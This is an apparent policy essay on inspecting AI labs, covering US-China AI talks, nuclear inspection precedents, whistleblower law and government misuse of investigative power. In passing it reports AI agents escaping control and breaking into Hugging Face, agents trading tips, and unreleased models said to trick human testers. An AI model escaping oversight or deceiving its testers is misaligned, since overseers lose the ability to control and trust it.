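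In some respects, protecting secrets during inspections is harder for AI than for nuclear weapons. Under the 2010 New START treaty, American and Russian inspectors could count the warheads on a missile while covers hid their design. Checking a ban on AI research would mean reading code and experimental results, and an inspector who understood a new training method could take it home without copying a file. A data centre used for AI research may also serve banks, hospitals and the army, so an inspector looking for one forbidden training run could learn about all of them.

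Former American officials have said openly that safety talks with Chinese AI experts would give Washington insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities, according to *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026). That is a good reason for the United States to take part, but on Coe and Vaynman's theory it also encourages China to reveal little. The United States has its own secrets to guard, since Bessent calls American labs' technological lead the best defence against dangerous Chinese models.

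In other respects AI is easier to inspect. Mobile missiles and submarines survive an attack because the enemy doesn't know where they are, but satellites can already find a large data centre. Counting the chips inside would reveal how much computing power a country has, but not how to build its models. The timed calculations in Belfield's plan would reveal even less, and an automated code reviewer could in principle report only whether it had found a violation.

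That last method would require both sides to trust the AI reviewer. Each would need to know that it was competent, that nobody had tricked it and that it was not passing secrets to the other side. Inspectors would also have to confirm that it had seen all the code. The two governments could examine the reviewer together before using it, but neither could easily rule out a hidden flaw that the other had planted.

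The strength of the objection therefore depends on what a deal limits. A cap on very large training runs could rely mainly on counting chips and measuring power use, and might expose less than many nuclear inspections do. A ban on research requires much closer access, which makes Coe and Vaynman's objection stronger than it was for nuclear weapons. A state willing to accept the cap might therefore reasonably refuse the ban.

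### Where the United States and China stand

The United States and China have not agreed to inspect anything. At a summit in Beijing in May 2026, they agreed to start a new round of talks on AI safety. On 20 September, Bessent met Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York and proposed that each country alert the other to serious AI incidents. The proposal excluded chip export controls, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). China's commerce ministry said that the countries had held their first AI dialogue as part of that round of trade talks (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication*, 2026).

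The United States and China announced a communication channel for AI incidents on 26 September, after President Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that they also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications. Some observers compared the channel to the Cold War "red telephone", but Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that nobody had explained which incidents would justify a call or what the caller would have to disclose. Experts interviewed by Lim and Kok (2026) for *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* thought the two countries could cooperate on shared weaknesses such as cybersecurity, though mistrust would limit how much.

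China said the next round of the dialogue would take place in November (Xinhua, *Urgent*, 2026). Shortly before Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said it would cover the exchange of testing methods as well as the alert channel (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). After the meeting, Bessent said the leaders had agreed that no major military operation should start without human involvement. China's account, in Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), quotes Xi as wanting AI to remain under human control, but mentions neither military decisions nor the dialogue. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither side has explained how the military understanding would work.

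Ng (2026) reports in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that disputes over chips continue alongside the talks. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened restrictions on advanced chips, including those that Chinese customers rent in overseas data centres. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

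The alert channel avoids Coe and Vaynman's problem because each government decides what to tell the other, but this also means the channel verifies very little. A government can only pass on what it knows, and OpenAI did not connect its own models to the break-in at Hugging Face until four days after Hugging Face announced it. A government that receives a warning or a denial also has no right to see the logs behind it. The channel could still prevent a dangerous mistake if American AI agents escaped into a Chinese power company's network, since an early call might persuade Beijing that it was dealing with an accident rather than an attack.

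Washington and Moscow opened a hotline in 1963 but did not agree to inspect each other's missile bases until 1987. For AI, shared testing methods could be a step between communication and inspection. If American and Chinese institutes ran the same test on their own countries' models, they could compare the results without exchanging weights or admitting visitors. Each side would still have to trust the other's results, but could ask precise questions about any that looked implausible.

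## What can whistleblowers reveal that inspectors cannot?

An inspector can order a company to hand over a report only after learning, or guessing, that the report exists. An employee may know because they wrote it. But employees can rarely prove what they know, since copying files may be illegal and the company can deny what they remember. Insiders and inspectors therefore achieve most together, because the insider can tell the inspector which records to compel the company to produce.

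### Natanz and Dimona

On 14 August 2002 the National Council of Resistance of Iran, an exiled opposition group, announced in Washington that Iran was secretly building nuclear plants at Natanz and Arak. The group wanted to overthrow Iran's government, and some later accounts trace its information to Israeli intelligence. It also made an important mistake in describing Natanz as a plant for making nuclear fuel. That December a Washington think tank concluded from satellite pictures that Iran was going to enrich uranium there.

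IAEA inspectors visited in February 2003 and saw a pilot plant and underground halls meant for more than 50,000 centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. Iran said it had broken no rule, because its agreement with the agency required it to declare a new plant only 180 days before nuclear material arrived. It also said it had never tested its centrifuges with uranium. The inspectors asked to take samples at a workshop in Tehran where Iran had built centrifuges. Iran made them wait for months and renovated the building, but swabs taken that August still picked up particles of enriched uranium. In October Iran admitted to the tests, which it should have reported. The opposition group had told the agency where to look, but the agency needed the samples to show that Iran's statement about testing was false.

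Israel never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so the IAEA had no right to enter its nuclear centre near Dimona. American scientists who visited by arrangement in the 1960s did not find the underground plant where Israel later separated plutonium for weapons. Mordechai Vanunu, a technician who worked there until 1985, secretly took about 60 photographs and gave them to the *Sunday Times* in London. The newspaper had nuclear scientists check his account and published it on 5 October 1986, with an estimate that Israel had made 100 to 200 warheads.

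By then Vanunu was a prisoner. An Israeli agent had lured him from London to Rome, where others drugged him and shipped him to Israel. A court tried him behind closed doors and convicted him of treason and espionage. He served 18 years, more than 11 of them in solitary confinement. No inspector could follow up his evidence. Israel still neither confirms nor denies having nuclear weapons, and outside experts disagree about how many it has.

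### Subpoenas without an insider

California's attorney general has legal powers over OpenAI but seems to lack inside information. In November 2026 the state sued the company over the attack on Hugging Face. The attorney general's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI recently admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. According to the complaint, the company answered subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders.

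These are one side's allegations at the start of a lawsuit. If they are accurate, the state's questioning got it a number that OpenAI had not volunteered, but little that would help anyone understand the incidents. An employee who had worked on some of the 80 incidents could have told the state which teams investigated them and what the internal reports were called. The state could then have demanded those reports by name, and OpenAI would have found it much harder to respond with a blog post.

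Whistleblowers matter most when people inside a company know about a problem and the company keeps quiet, as Reuters' sources say happened with the German wiki. Whistleblowers can't report what nobody has noticed, such as Anthropic's break-ins before the company searched its logs.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

Until 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticise the company or reveal that they had made this promise. Those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. The news site Vox exposed the agreements in May 2024. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, who campaign for stronger protections, report in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (2026) that Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, put nearly $2 million at risk by refusing to sign. OpenAI released former employees from the promise after the press coverage.

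That July the *Washington Post* reported that whistleblowers had complained about OpenAI to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which enforces US securities law. They alleged that OpenAI required staff to get its consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities, and to give up any reward for doing so. An SEC rule forbids companies from impeding anyone who wants to report a possible securities violation to the agency. OpenAI said its policies protected employees' right to make legally protected disclosures.

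The SEC's rule concerns securities violations, and a dangerous experiment may not involve one. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind raised this problem in an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They wrote that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal acts, but many of the risks they worried about were not yet illegal.

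A lawsuit against Elon Musk's xAI shows the limits of whistleblower protection. Devin Kim, an engineer, says the company fired him in September 2025, just before he was to present to its leaders on safety. Kim sued in June 2026 under California law, which at the time of the dismissal protected employees who reported violations of the law but not those who warned of lawful dangers. The suit therefore argues that xAI's neglect of safety "virtually guaranteed" that it would commit unlawful acts, as quoted in Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026). xAI did not immediately comment.

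### What California protects

SB 53, in force since January 2026, goes beyond illegal acts. Its whistleblower section, published by FindLaw, protects "covered employees", whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not punish them for a disclosure, or use a contract to prevent one, if they have reasonable cause to believe that:

- the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety because of a catastrophic risk, or
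- the developer has broken SB 53, for instance by failing to report an incident or misleading the public about its safeguards.

They can take this information to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a covered colleague with the authority to investigate or fix the problem.

The largest developers must also let covered employees report anonymously inside the company. Employees need only act in good faith to use this channel, and the company must update them monthly on what it is doing about their report. Officers and directors see the reports and responses every quarter, except any that accuse them personally.

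An employee who sues over retaliation must show that the disclosure probably contributed to the employer's action. The developer must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have taken the same action without the disclosure. This rule matters because employers usually give another reason for what they did. Sayidali and colleagues describe a senior safety executive whom OpenAI dismissed in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said she had discriminated against a male employee, which she denies, and outsiders cannot tell who is right.

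California's SB 53 does not protect many of the people who might see a danger first. A July 2025 version protected "employees and contractors", according to Senator Scott Wiener's *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, but a California State Assembly analysis notes that legislators later removed contractors. SB 53 would not have protected a contractor who noticed that Anthropic's bioweapon filters were off and told the state.

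Even employees may not know whether SB 53 protects them. *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis from the Institute for Law & AI, suggests that the law's definition of a covered employee might include everyone who works on information security or only part of the safety team. An older law still protects employees outside that definition if they report illegal acts, but not if they report a danger that is legal.

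Covered employees face a high threshold. The harm they foresee must reach the scale that SB 53 calls catastrophic, come from a single incident, and involve help with weapons of mass destruction, a serious crime by an unsupervised model, or a model's escape from control. An engineer who saw OpenAI's agents trading tips on the German wiki would have had to decide whether this was a warning of catastrophe, with their job depending on the answer. LawAI also points out that an employee can use the anonymous channel in good faith but has no claim under SB 53 if the company identifies and punishes them and a court finds that they lacked reasonable cause.

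The state can fine a company only $10,000 for retaliation, which is trivial for a frontier developer, though a successful lawsuit could cost it much more. The law does not protect anyone who goes to the press, even in an emergency.

### What Europe protects

The EU's AI Office opened its own reporting channel in November 2025. According to the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, anyone professionally connected to a provider of general-purpose AI models can use it, anonymously and in any official EU language. The Law Society of Ireland's *EU sets up whistleblower tool for AI Act* describes an encrypted inbox that lets officials ask further questions without learning who the person is. The office should report back on what it has done within three months, or six in exceptional cases.

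The EU's Whistleblower Directive has covered reports about the AI Act only since 2 August 2026, according to eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*. The directive is broader than SB 53. It protects contractors, former staff, job applicants, and relatives who might suffer retaliation at work. It also protects people who go public if the authorities fail to act in time or the public is in imminent danger.

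The directive covers acts that break EU rules or defeat their purpose, so it does not cover a danger that the AI Act does not address. It also leaves classified information to national law. The most serious gap for the largest developers may be geographic. A researcher in San Francisco can send the AI Office a report, but if the company fires them, they will probably have to rely on American law, so their main protection is anonymity.

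### The stalled federal bill

The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, a US Senate bill, would fill several of SB 53's gaps. It would cover contractors and former staff, and let them report to regulators, law enforcement or any member of Congress. They could report a breach of federal law, a security lapse that might let someone steal an advanced model, or a failure to respond properly to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. The bill sets no minimum number of deaths, and the danger need not involve anything illegal.

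Under the bill, a worker who suffered retaliation would complain to the Labor Department and could go to court if the department had not decided within 180 days. Remedies would include reinstatement and double back pay. No employment contract could waive these rights or force the worker into private arbitration first. The bill provides no reward or anonymous channel and does not protect disclosures to the public.

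Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act with members of both parties on 15 May 2025, and the Senate referred it to committee that day. Supporters included 22 groups that wrote to the committee's chairman, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. But Legisletter's *S. 1792* listed no further action by June 2026. Unless Congress passes the bill before its term ends in early January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

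The bill would do little for people who work on secret government AI. It protects only lawful disclosures, and giving classified information to someone without clearance is usually a crime. An intelligence employee can go to an inspector general or the congressional intelligence committees, but generally cannot sue over retaliation. President Trump has dismissed many inspectors general, so an employee might also wonder how long the one receiving the report would stay in office. Newsroom America reported that another Senate bill, on whistleblowers at federal contractors, was on the House's schedule for 30 November 2026.

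### Where insiders have gone instead

No count of reports made to California's attorney general or through the EU's tool had become public by early December 2026. SB 53 requires the attorney general to publish anonymised annual summaries from January 2027, which should provide the first official figures for California.

Most known cases went outside confidential reporting channels. Reuters learned about the wiki inquiry from people familiar with it. Jacob Coxon, who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, posted a warning on X in early September and testified to the New York City Council on 5 October. He said the companies did not know how to stop AI systems from pursuing goals their developers had not given them (Jamaica Observer's *‘Reckless’ AI firms can’t control models, says whistleblower* (2026)). In November, employees of both companies voiced alarm about unreleased models, and one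 source said the models could trick human testers (Morales's *Frontier AI employees alarmed that unseen Open AI and Anthropic models are* (2026)). Such accounts inform the public, but readers can't check them and SB 53 does not protect the people who give them. Successful confidential reports would leave no public trace, so judging from the known cases overstates how much insiders rely on publicity.

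In early October OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak, who had been a contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation, said he was told he was fired for how he had communicated with METR. OpenAI said all three had broken clear policies on sensitive information and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). In *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, with Alex Turner and Amber Scorah, 2026), Wang said she had opened an executive's email by accident and reported it within minutes, and Balesni said he had been told he talked too much to outside safety organisations.

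OpenAI has not published its evidence, so outsiders cannot judge whether the researchers mishandled anything. But the dispute shows a gap in SB 53, which does not list independent evaluators among those who can receive protected disclosures from employees. If an employee tells METR about a danger and the company fires the employee for it, the rule that shifts the burden of proof to the company may not apply. A legislature that wants companies to host embedded evaluators should add such evaluators to the list.

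### Mistaken tips, leaks and distrust

A false tip can do great damage if officials treat it as proof. An Iraqi defector code-named Curveball told German intelligence that Iraq had mobile laboratories for biological weapons, and the United States presented the claim to the UN Security Council in February 2003. That month UN inspectors visited a site the defector had described. They found a wall where trucks were supposed to drive through, and no trace of biological agents. But the American government had already decided to believe the tip, and the United States invaded in March. In 2011 the defector admitted that he had made the story up.

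The volume of tips is a more ordinary problem. In the year to September 2024, the SEC received almost 25,000 whistleblower tips, more than 14,000 of them from two people. An AI regulator would have far fewer companies to supervise, but it would still need staff who could tell a serious warning from a grievance.

Companies also worry that whistleblowers will expose their secrets. An employee who describes how to defeat a safeguard could help an attacker, and a competitor or foreign government could pay someone to pose as a whistleblower. These risks are a good reason to send technical details to a regulator instead of a newspaper, provided the regulator can keep them safe. LawAI notes that California guarantees neither anonymity nor confidentiality to people who report to the attorney general, which makes the press more attractive.

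Distrust among colleagues is harder to prevent. OpenAI defended the October dismissals by saying its work required "a high degree of trust". If managers think anyone in a meeting might report it, they may invite fewer people, and safety researchers could be the first they leave out, which would leave fewer people able to spot a problem. But punishing people who speak up also makes colleagues more guarded, and the three researchers said their dismissals had this effect at OpenAI. An internal channel that staff trust may reduce both problems, because employees have less reason to report a danger outside the company if the company fixes it.

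### Rewards, lawyers and the weight of a tip

The SEC pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the money it collects when penalties exceed $1 million, and paid 47 people more than $255 million in the year to September 2024. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010), a study of 216 alleged frauds at large American companies, offers some evidence that rewards work. Employees exposed 41% of the cases in health care, where a whistleblower can often claim a share of what the government recovers, and 14% in other industries. Health care differs from other industries in other ways, so rewards may not explain the whole gap.

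A percentage of the fine would often pay AI whistleblowers too little or nothing. SB 53's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, so the SEC's rates would yield at most $300,000, far less than Kokotajlo risked. Under the EU's AI Act, a company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined €300 million, 10% of which would be €30 million, but the EU offers no such reward. A warning about a lawful danger would earn nothing, because there would be no fine. Large percentages could also tempt an employee to wait while a violation grew. A fund that replaced the salary and shares of whistleblowers who lost their jobs would avoid these problems.

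Confidential legal advice costs much less and helps earlier, while an employee is still deciding what to do. A lawyer can explain whether SB 53 covers the employee, remove details that a regulator does not need, and pass on the report without naming its source. Since 2016, federal law has let employees and contractors disclose a trade secret in confidence to a lawyer or a government official if their only purpose is to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. Congress could extend this protection to disclosures about serious dangers that break no law. A lawyer cannot stop a company from firing someone, so advice works best alongside the protections in the federal bill.

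Legislators could also allow a regulator with a credible tip to order a company to preserve its logs and hand over specific documents, but require evidence from those records or another independent source before the regulator could impose a penalty. Under this rule, Curveball's story would have justified only the visit to the site. A malicious tip could still take up some of a company's staff time, but could not by itself lead to a fine.

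The main risk is that a company destroys the records before anyone can confirm an honest warning. A preservation order should therefore come first, with a penalty for disobeying it whether or not the tip was true. The regulator can protect its source by requesting the crucial report along with many others. If it already inspects some randomly chosen developers every year, a visit prompted by a tip can look like one of those inspections.

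## How could governments abuse the power to investigate labs?

Officials with the power to enter a laboratory on a credible tip could also use it to spy for another part of the government, harass a company whose views they dislike, or take its technology. Inspectors and investigators in other fields have faced credible accusations of all three.

### Spies among the inspectors in Iraq

The United Nations Special Commission (UNSCOM) had some of the strongest powers any inspectors have held. The Security Council created it in April 1991, after the Gulf War, to find and destroy Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and its missiles with a range above 150 kilometres. UNSCOM also helped the IAEA look for nuclear weapons work. In August the Council demanded that Iraq let inspectors go anywhere and fly over the country. Iraq had a strong reason to cooperate because it could not freely sell its oil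 until it complied.

But Iraq hid a great deal. The security services that guarded President Saddam Hussein also moved weapons files from site to site ahead of the inspectors. UNSCOM had no satellites or informants, so it asked governments for help. The United States lent it a U-2 spy plane with a pilot, and Israeli analysts helped interpret the pictures. Governments also lent UNSCOM many of its inspectors and kept paying them. From 1996, some inspectors carried radio scanners on surprise visits, hoping to hear guards order the files moved. UNSCOM's leaders approved this because it served the inspections.

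Foreign intelligence services were also interested in the recordings, because the guards who hid the files knew where the president was. In January 1999 American newspapers reported that the United States had used the eavesdropping for its own purposes. In March the *Washington Post* reported that American technicians had hidden antennas in the equipment that relayed pictures from UNSCOM's monitoring cameras, and that the antennas had picked up Iraqi military communications for about three years without the commission's knowledge. Richard Butler, the Australian diplomat who had led UNSCOM since 1997, denied that it had spied for any country.

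Iraq had already shut the inspectors out by then. They left in December 1998, just before the United States and Britain bombed the country, and many of the bombs hit the security services' buildings. The newspaper reports confirmed part of what Iraq had long alleged, and helped the governments that wanted UNSCOM abolished. The Security Council replaced it in December 1999, but the new inspectors did not enter Iraq until November 2002. A Senate inquiry later found that after 1998 American intelligence had no human source inside Iraq reporting on its weapons. Governments came to rely more on defectors such as Curveball, whose false claims about weapons laboratories helped make the case for war.

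UNMOVIC, the new UN weapons inspection body for Iraq, hired its inspectors as UN employees and paid them itself. Hans Blix, who led it, accepted tips from intelligence services but would not give them information in return. An AI regulator could adopt the same rules. It could accept a warning from the NSA that a model had escaped without telling the agency how the developer trains its models.

Such separation is hard to maintain when the government's best hacking specialists work for the intelligence agencies. An expert on loan to a regulator for six months returns to their agency with everything they have learned. Permanent staff would reduce that risk, but the regulator would have to pay them enough to compete with the developers. The regulator should also let a developer examine any device or program that inspectors bring in. UNSCOM left the camera relays to American technicians, which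 gave them the chance to hide the antennas.

### An investigation as punishment

In November 2023 Media Matters, an American nonprofit that monitors the press, reported that advertisements on Elon Musk's social network X were appearing beside antisemitic posts. X sued the group, and the attorneys general of Texas and Missouri demanded its records. Federal courts blocked both demands, finding that they were probably retaliation for the group's reporting.

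On 20 May 2025 the FTC sent Media Matters a demand of its own. According to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, in *Media Matters for America v. Federal Trade Commission* (2025), the 16-page demand covered 20 categories of material, including the group's budgets, its methods for evaluating news sources and its communications with anyone connected to 13 other organisations. It did not say what violation the agency suspected, although the law requires this. Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chair, had promised while seeking the job to stand up to "the radical left" and investigate advertising boycotts. He had since hired three people who had publicly attacked Media Matters.

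A district judge blocked the demand on 15 August, and in October the appeals court voted two to one to keep the block in place. The majority thought the judge could reasonably infer retaliation from Ferguson's statements, the staff's hostility, the breadth of the demand and the lack of an explanation for it. But it stressed that this was a preliminary finding and that Media Matters would face "daunting legal hurdles" in proving its case. The dissenting judge, Justin Walker, noted that the FTC had sent 17 demands in a wider inquiry into whether advertisers had illegally colluded, and that there was no record of any decision-maker at the agency mentioning Media Matters before that inquiry began. The majority replied that the FTC had not shown that its other demands were as broad.

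No court settled the question. The FTC withdrew the demand on 16 April 2026, three days after the appeals court heard arguments, and said a settlement with three advertising agencies had resolved the matter. Media Matters dropped its lawsuit in May. It said the FTC had promised never to send it a "substantially similar" demand, according to the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *Andrew Ferguson targets news media as FTC chair* (2025).

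By then the investigation had already hurt Media Matters much as a punishment would. Some partner organisations had stopped talking to it, and its editors had held back a story about the FTC. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, had received a similar demand and handed over more than 41,000 pages before the FTC withdrew that demand too. The ACLU of D.C.'s *Media Matters for America v. Federal Trade Commission* (2026) argues that the burdens of an investigation can themselves punish speech, whatever the investigators find.

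Ferguson's FTC is now investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. This inquiry is much harder to portray as revenge because the incidents both companies disclosed gave the FTC an obvious reason to investigate, and because the two companies are competitors. An AI regulator could make targeting easier to detect by sending every frontier developer the same basic questions and explaining any extra ones in writing.

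The speed of court relief matters as much as the final ruling. Media Matters won its injunction 53 days after it sued. A company that receives an FTC demand normally can't challenge it in court until the agency asks a court to enforce it, but the judges made an exception because the demand to Media Matters was already restricting the group's speech. In April 2026 the Supreme Court unanimously ruled that a subpoena for a nonprofit's donor information had injured the group before any court enforced it, as Greenfield, Henthorne and colleagues (2026) explain in *First Choice Women's Resource Centers, Inc. v. Davenport*. The law firm King & Spalding suggests in *Decision Analysis—First Choice Women's Resource Centers v. Davenport* (2026) that the ruling will also help companies that receive civil investigative demands.

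It may not help AI developers much, because a company asked for its incident logs would struggle to show that the request had frightened off supporters or silenced anyone. An AI law could instead give every developer a right to a hearing within days, on any ground.

### The Pentagon's case against Anthropic

Anthropic's dispute with the Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, is evidence of how officials may treat a frontier developer that refuses them something, though it did not involve an inspection. Judge Rita Lin of the federal district court in San Francisco set out the undisputed facts in *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026).

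Anthropic let the Defense Department use its model Claude for most purposes, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. The department wanted a contract allowing "all lawful uses". On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, gave the company three days to agree. He said that if it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label for suppliers whose products might endanger national security. Alternatively, he said, he might use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, and on 3 March Hegseth formally designated the company a supply-chain risk.

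The department relied on two different laws, so two courts reviewed its actions. Lin ruled on 27 August, and the D.C. Circuit ruled 2–1 on 25 September in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026).

| Question | Lin | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Which law? | A military procurement law, section 3252 | A broader supply-chain security law of 2018 |
| Was Anthropic a supply-chain risk? | No | Yes, because it trains Claude to refuse some tasks, whatever its motive |
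| Why did the government act? | To punish Anthropic for criticising it | Because Anthropic refused a contract term the department considered essential |
| Did Anthropic get a fair hearing? | No, the hearing should have come first | Yes, a prompt hearing afterwards was enough |
| Result | Designation struck down | Designation upheld |

The courts disagreed more about the government's motive than about the law. The D.C. Circuit had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower law, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). On the motive, Lin noted that the government had proposed to treat Anthropic as essential to national security only days before calling it a danger, and that it kept negotiating with the company afterwards. The government's entire justification was in a four-page memorandum. The D.C. Circuit gave more weight to a dispute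 over whether Anthropic's terms allowed the use of Claude in a military operation abroad, which had left the department unsure that the model would work when needed.

Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, who filed a brief supporting the department, makes the same point in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026), arguing that an army faces uncertainty if a supplier "reserves control over lawful military uses of its technology". That uncertainty is a good reason to buy from someone else, and Lin agreed that the department could. But it does not explain why the government also barred defence contractors from dealings with Anthropic that had nothing to do with the military.

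Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented in the D.C. Circuit, warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that it would probably agree to the rehearing.

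The department that decided whether Anthropic was a threat was also its customer and its opponent in a negotiation. A law could let a department stop buying from a developer but let only an agency with no contract at stake decide whether the developer is dangerous. This would help against an ambitious official, but less against a president, who can direct both agencies. Trump's order, issued the day Hegseth's deadline expired, applied to the whole government.

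### The June directive

At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a letter in which the Commerce Department ordered it to stop all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from using its two most powerful models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to the law firm HSF Kramer, Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply. It had no reliable way to sort users by nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

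The department did not publish its legal basis. Rozenshtein, a law professor who had filed a brief for Anthropic in the Pentagon case, thinks it probably relied on export controls (*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, 2026). These let officials impose a licence requirement on a single company by letter. Rozenshtein finds that basis plausible for controlling model weights but much more doubtful for controlling people who only send prompts to a model. In January the House of Representatives had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote use, which suggests that many members thought existing law did not cover it.

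The two sides also disagreed about the danger. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said a trusted partner had found a way past Fable's safeguards that could make a cyberweapon work, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the method was narrow and had exposed only minor flaws that other public models could also find. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict those other models. Hegseth publicly celebrated the order, which Commerce lifted on 30 June. Legion, a legal technology company whose Canadian staff had lost access, challenged the order in court, but Anthropic never did.

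The designation and the directive show that an administration in a quarrel with a developer can do it serious harm within hours, while a court may take months to respond. They don't show how inspectors would behave, because officials needed no access to Anthropic's laboratory for either. Opponents of investigative access can reasonably ask why such officials should get another power. Supporters can reply that in June there was no impartial way to establish the facts. An independent inspectorate could have tested the reported flaw, and the same flaw in competing models, within days. That reply works for the June directive but not for the Pentagon dispute, because no test of Claude could have settled what its contract should allow.

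Secrecy makes favouritism harder to spot. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, contrasts the EU's published powers with the voluntary American testing scheme, which uses a classified threshold. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* accepts that the June action may have been legitimate. But it warns that under secret rules a president could hold back one company's model and approve a model from a competitor, perhaps a company in which the president's family had invested. It calls for public disclosure and access to the courts whenever officials restrict a model, whichever law they use, and possibly a way for Congress to overturn the restriction.

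### A search in Paris and the judge's role

French investigators searched X's Paris offices in February 2026. Prosecutors had opened a criminal investigation a year earlier, after complaints that X had manipulated the algorithm that chooses what users see. They later extended it to Holocaust denial and sexual deepfakes by Grok, the site's AI chatbot. The prosecutors said they wanted X to obey French law, while X called the investigation political. X had refused to hand over the algorithm in 2025, and one reason it gave was that an expert who would examine it had campaigned for people to leave the platform. Both accounts could be partly right, because Grok's output gave prosecutors a genuine reason to investigate, but a biased expert could still misuse what the investigation produced.

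A judge who must approve a search in advance can ask whether officials have enough evidence and whether the search is too broad. American agencies can demand documents without a judge's approval, so no judge saw the FTC's demand to Media Matters before the agency sent it.

Prior approval is a weaker safeguard when the judge hears only the government's side. In 2016 and 2017 the FBI obtained four orders from a secret court to wiretap Carter Page, a former adviser to Trump's campaign. The Justice Department's inspector general later found 17 significant errors or omissions in the applications. The judges could not consider facts that the FBI had left out. An AI law could require a lawyer with a security clearance to argue against each secret application, and require the agency to disclose any contract dispute or public quarrel between the government and the developer. A judge who had read Ferguson's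 statements would at least have asked why the FTC wanted information about Media Matters' editorial methods.

### Taking the technology

In December 2017, 20 investigators from China's antitrust authority spent four days in the Shanghai offices of DuPont, an American chemical company. According to the *Wall Street Journal*, which spoke to people briefed on the raid, the investigators demanded passwords to DuPont's worldwide research network and seized computers. At the time, DuPont was in arbitration with a former Chinese partner that it suspected of obtaining its technology. DuPont had no way to find out what happened to the material. Nobody has publicly shown that the investigators gave the partner anything, and China denies forcing foreign companies to give up their secrets.

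An AI developer would have more to lose, because a stolen chemical process still needs a factory, whereas anyone with enough computers can run a stolen model at once and retrain it to remove its restrictions. If the Pentagon had held a copy of Claude's weights for a safety inspection in February 2026, it would have had the technical means to use the model in ways Anthropic's contract prohibited. Hegseth's threat to use the Defense Production Act suggests that officials wanted those uses badly enough to consider forcing Anthropic to allow them.

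An agency can use a model for its own purposes while testing it. The NSA, which runs the classified hacking tests, also breaks into foreign computers. If a test revealed an unknown flaw in a foreign telephone network, the agency could exploit the flaw without copying anything from the developer.

Legislators could allow officials to use inspection material only to enforce safety law, which would be the simplest limit on how they use what they learn. Courts can apply that rule to documents, for example by refusing to accept them as evidence in a tax case, but they can do much less about what an official remembers. The risk of seizure is another reason not to give a regulator its own copy of the weights.

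Any such limit also has to bind the rest of the government. The Commerce Department contains both the center that tests models by agreement and the bureau that administers export controls, so a developer that showed the testers a weakness might find it cited in the next directive. That does not seem to have happened in June, when the complaint reportedly came from Amazon, an investor in Anthropic. But HSF Kramer notes that Anthropic had given the government an early look at the model and worked with it to reduce the risks, and other developers may now hesitate to do the same. Inspectors who find a model helping someone build a biological weapon must still be able to warn the police, so instead of banning all sharing, the law could allow them to pass on specified dangers in writing, with a copy to a judge.

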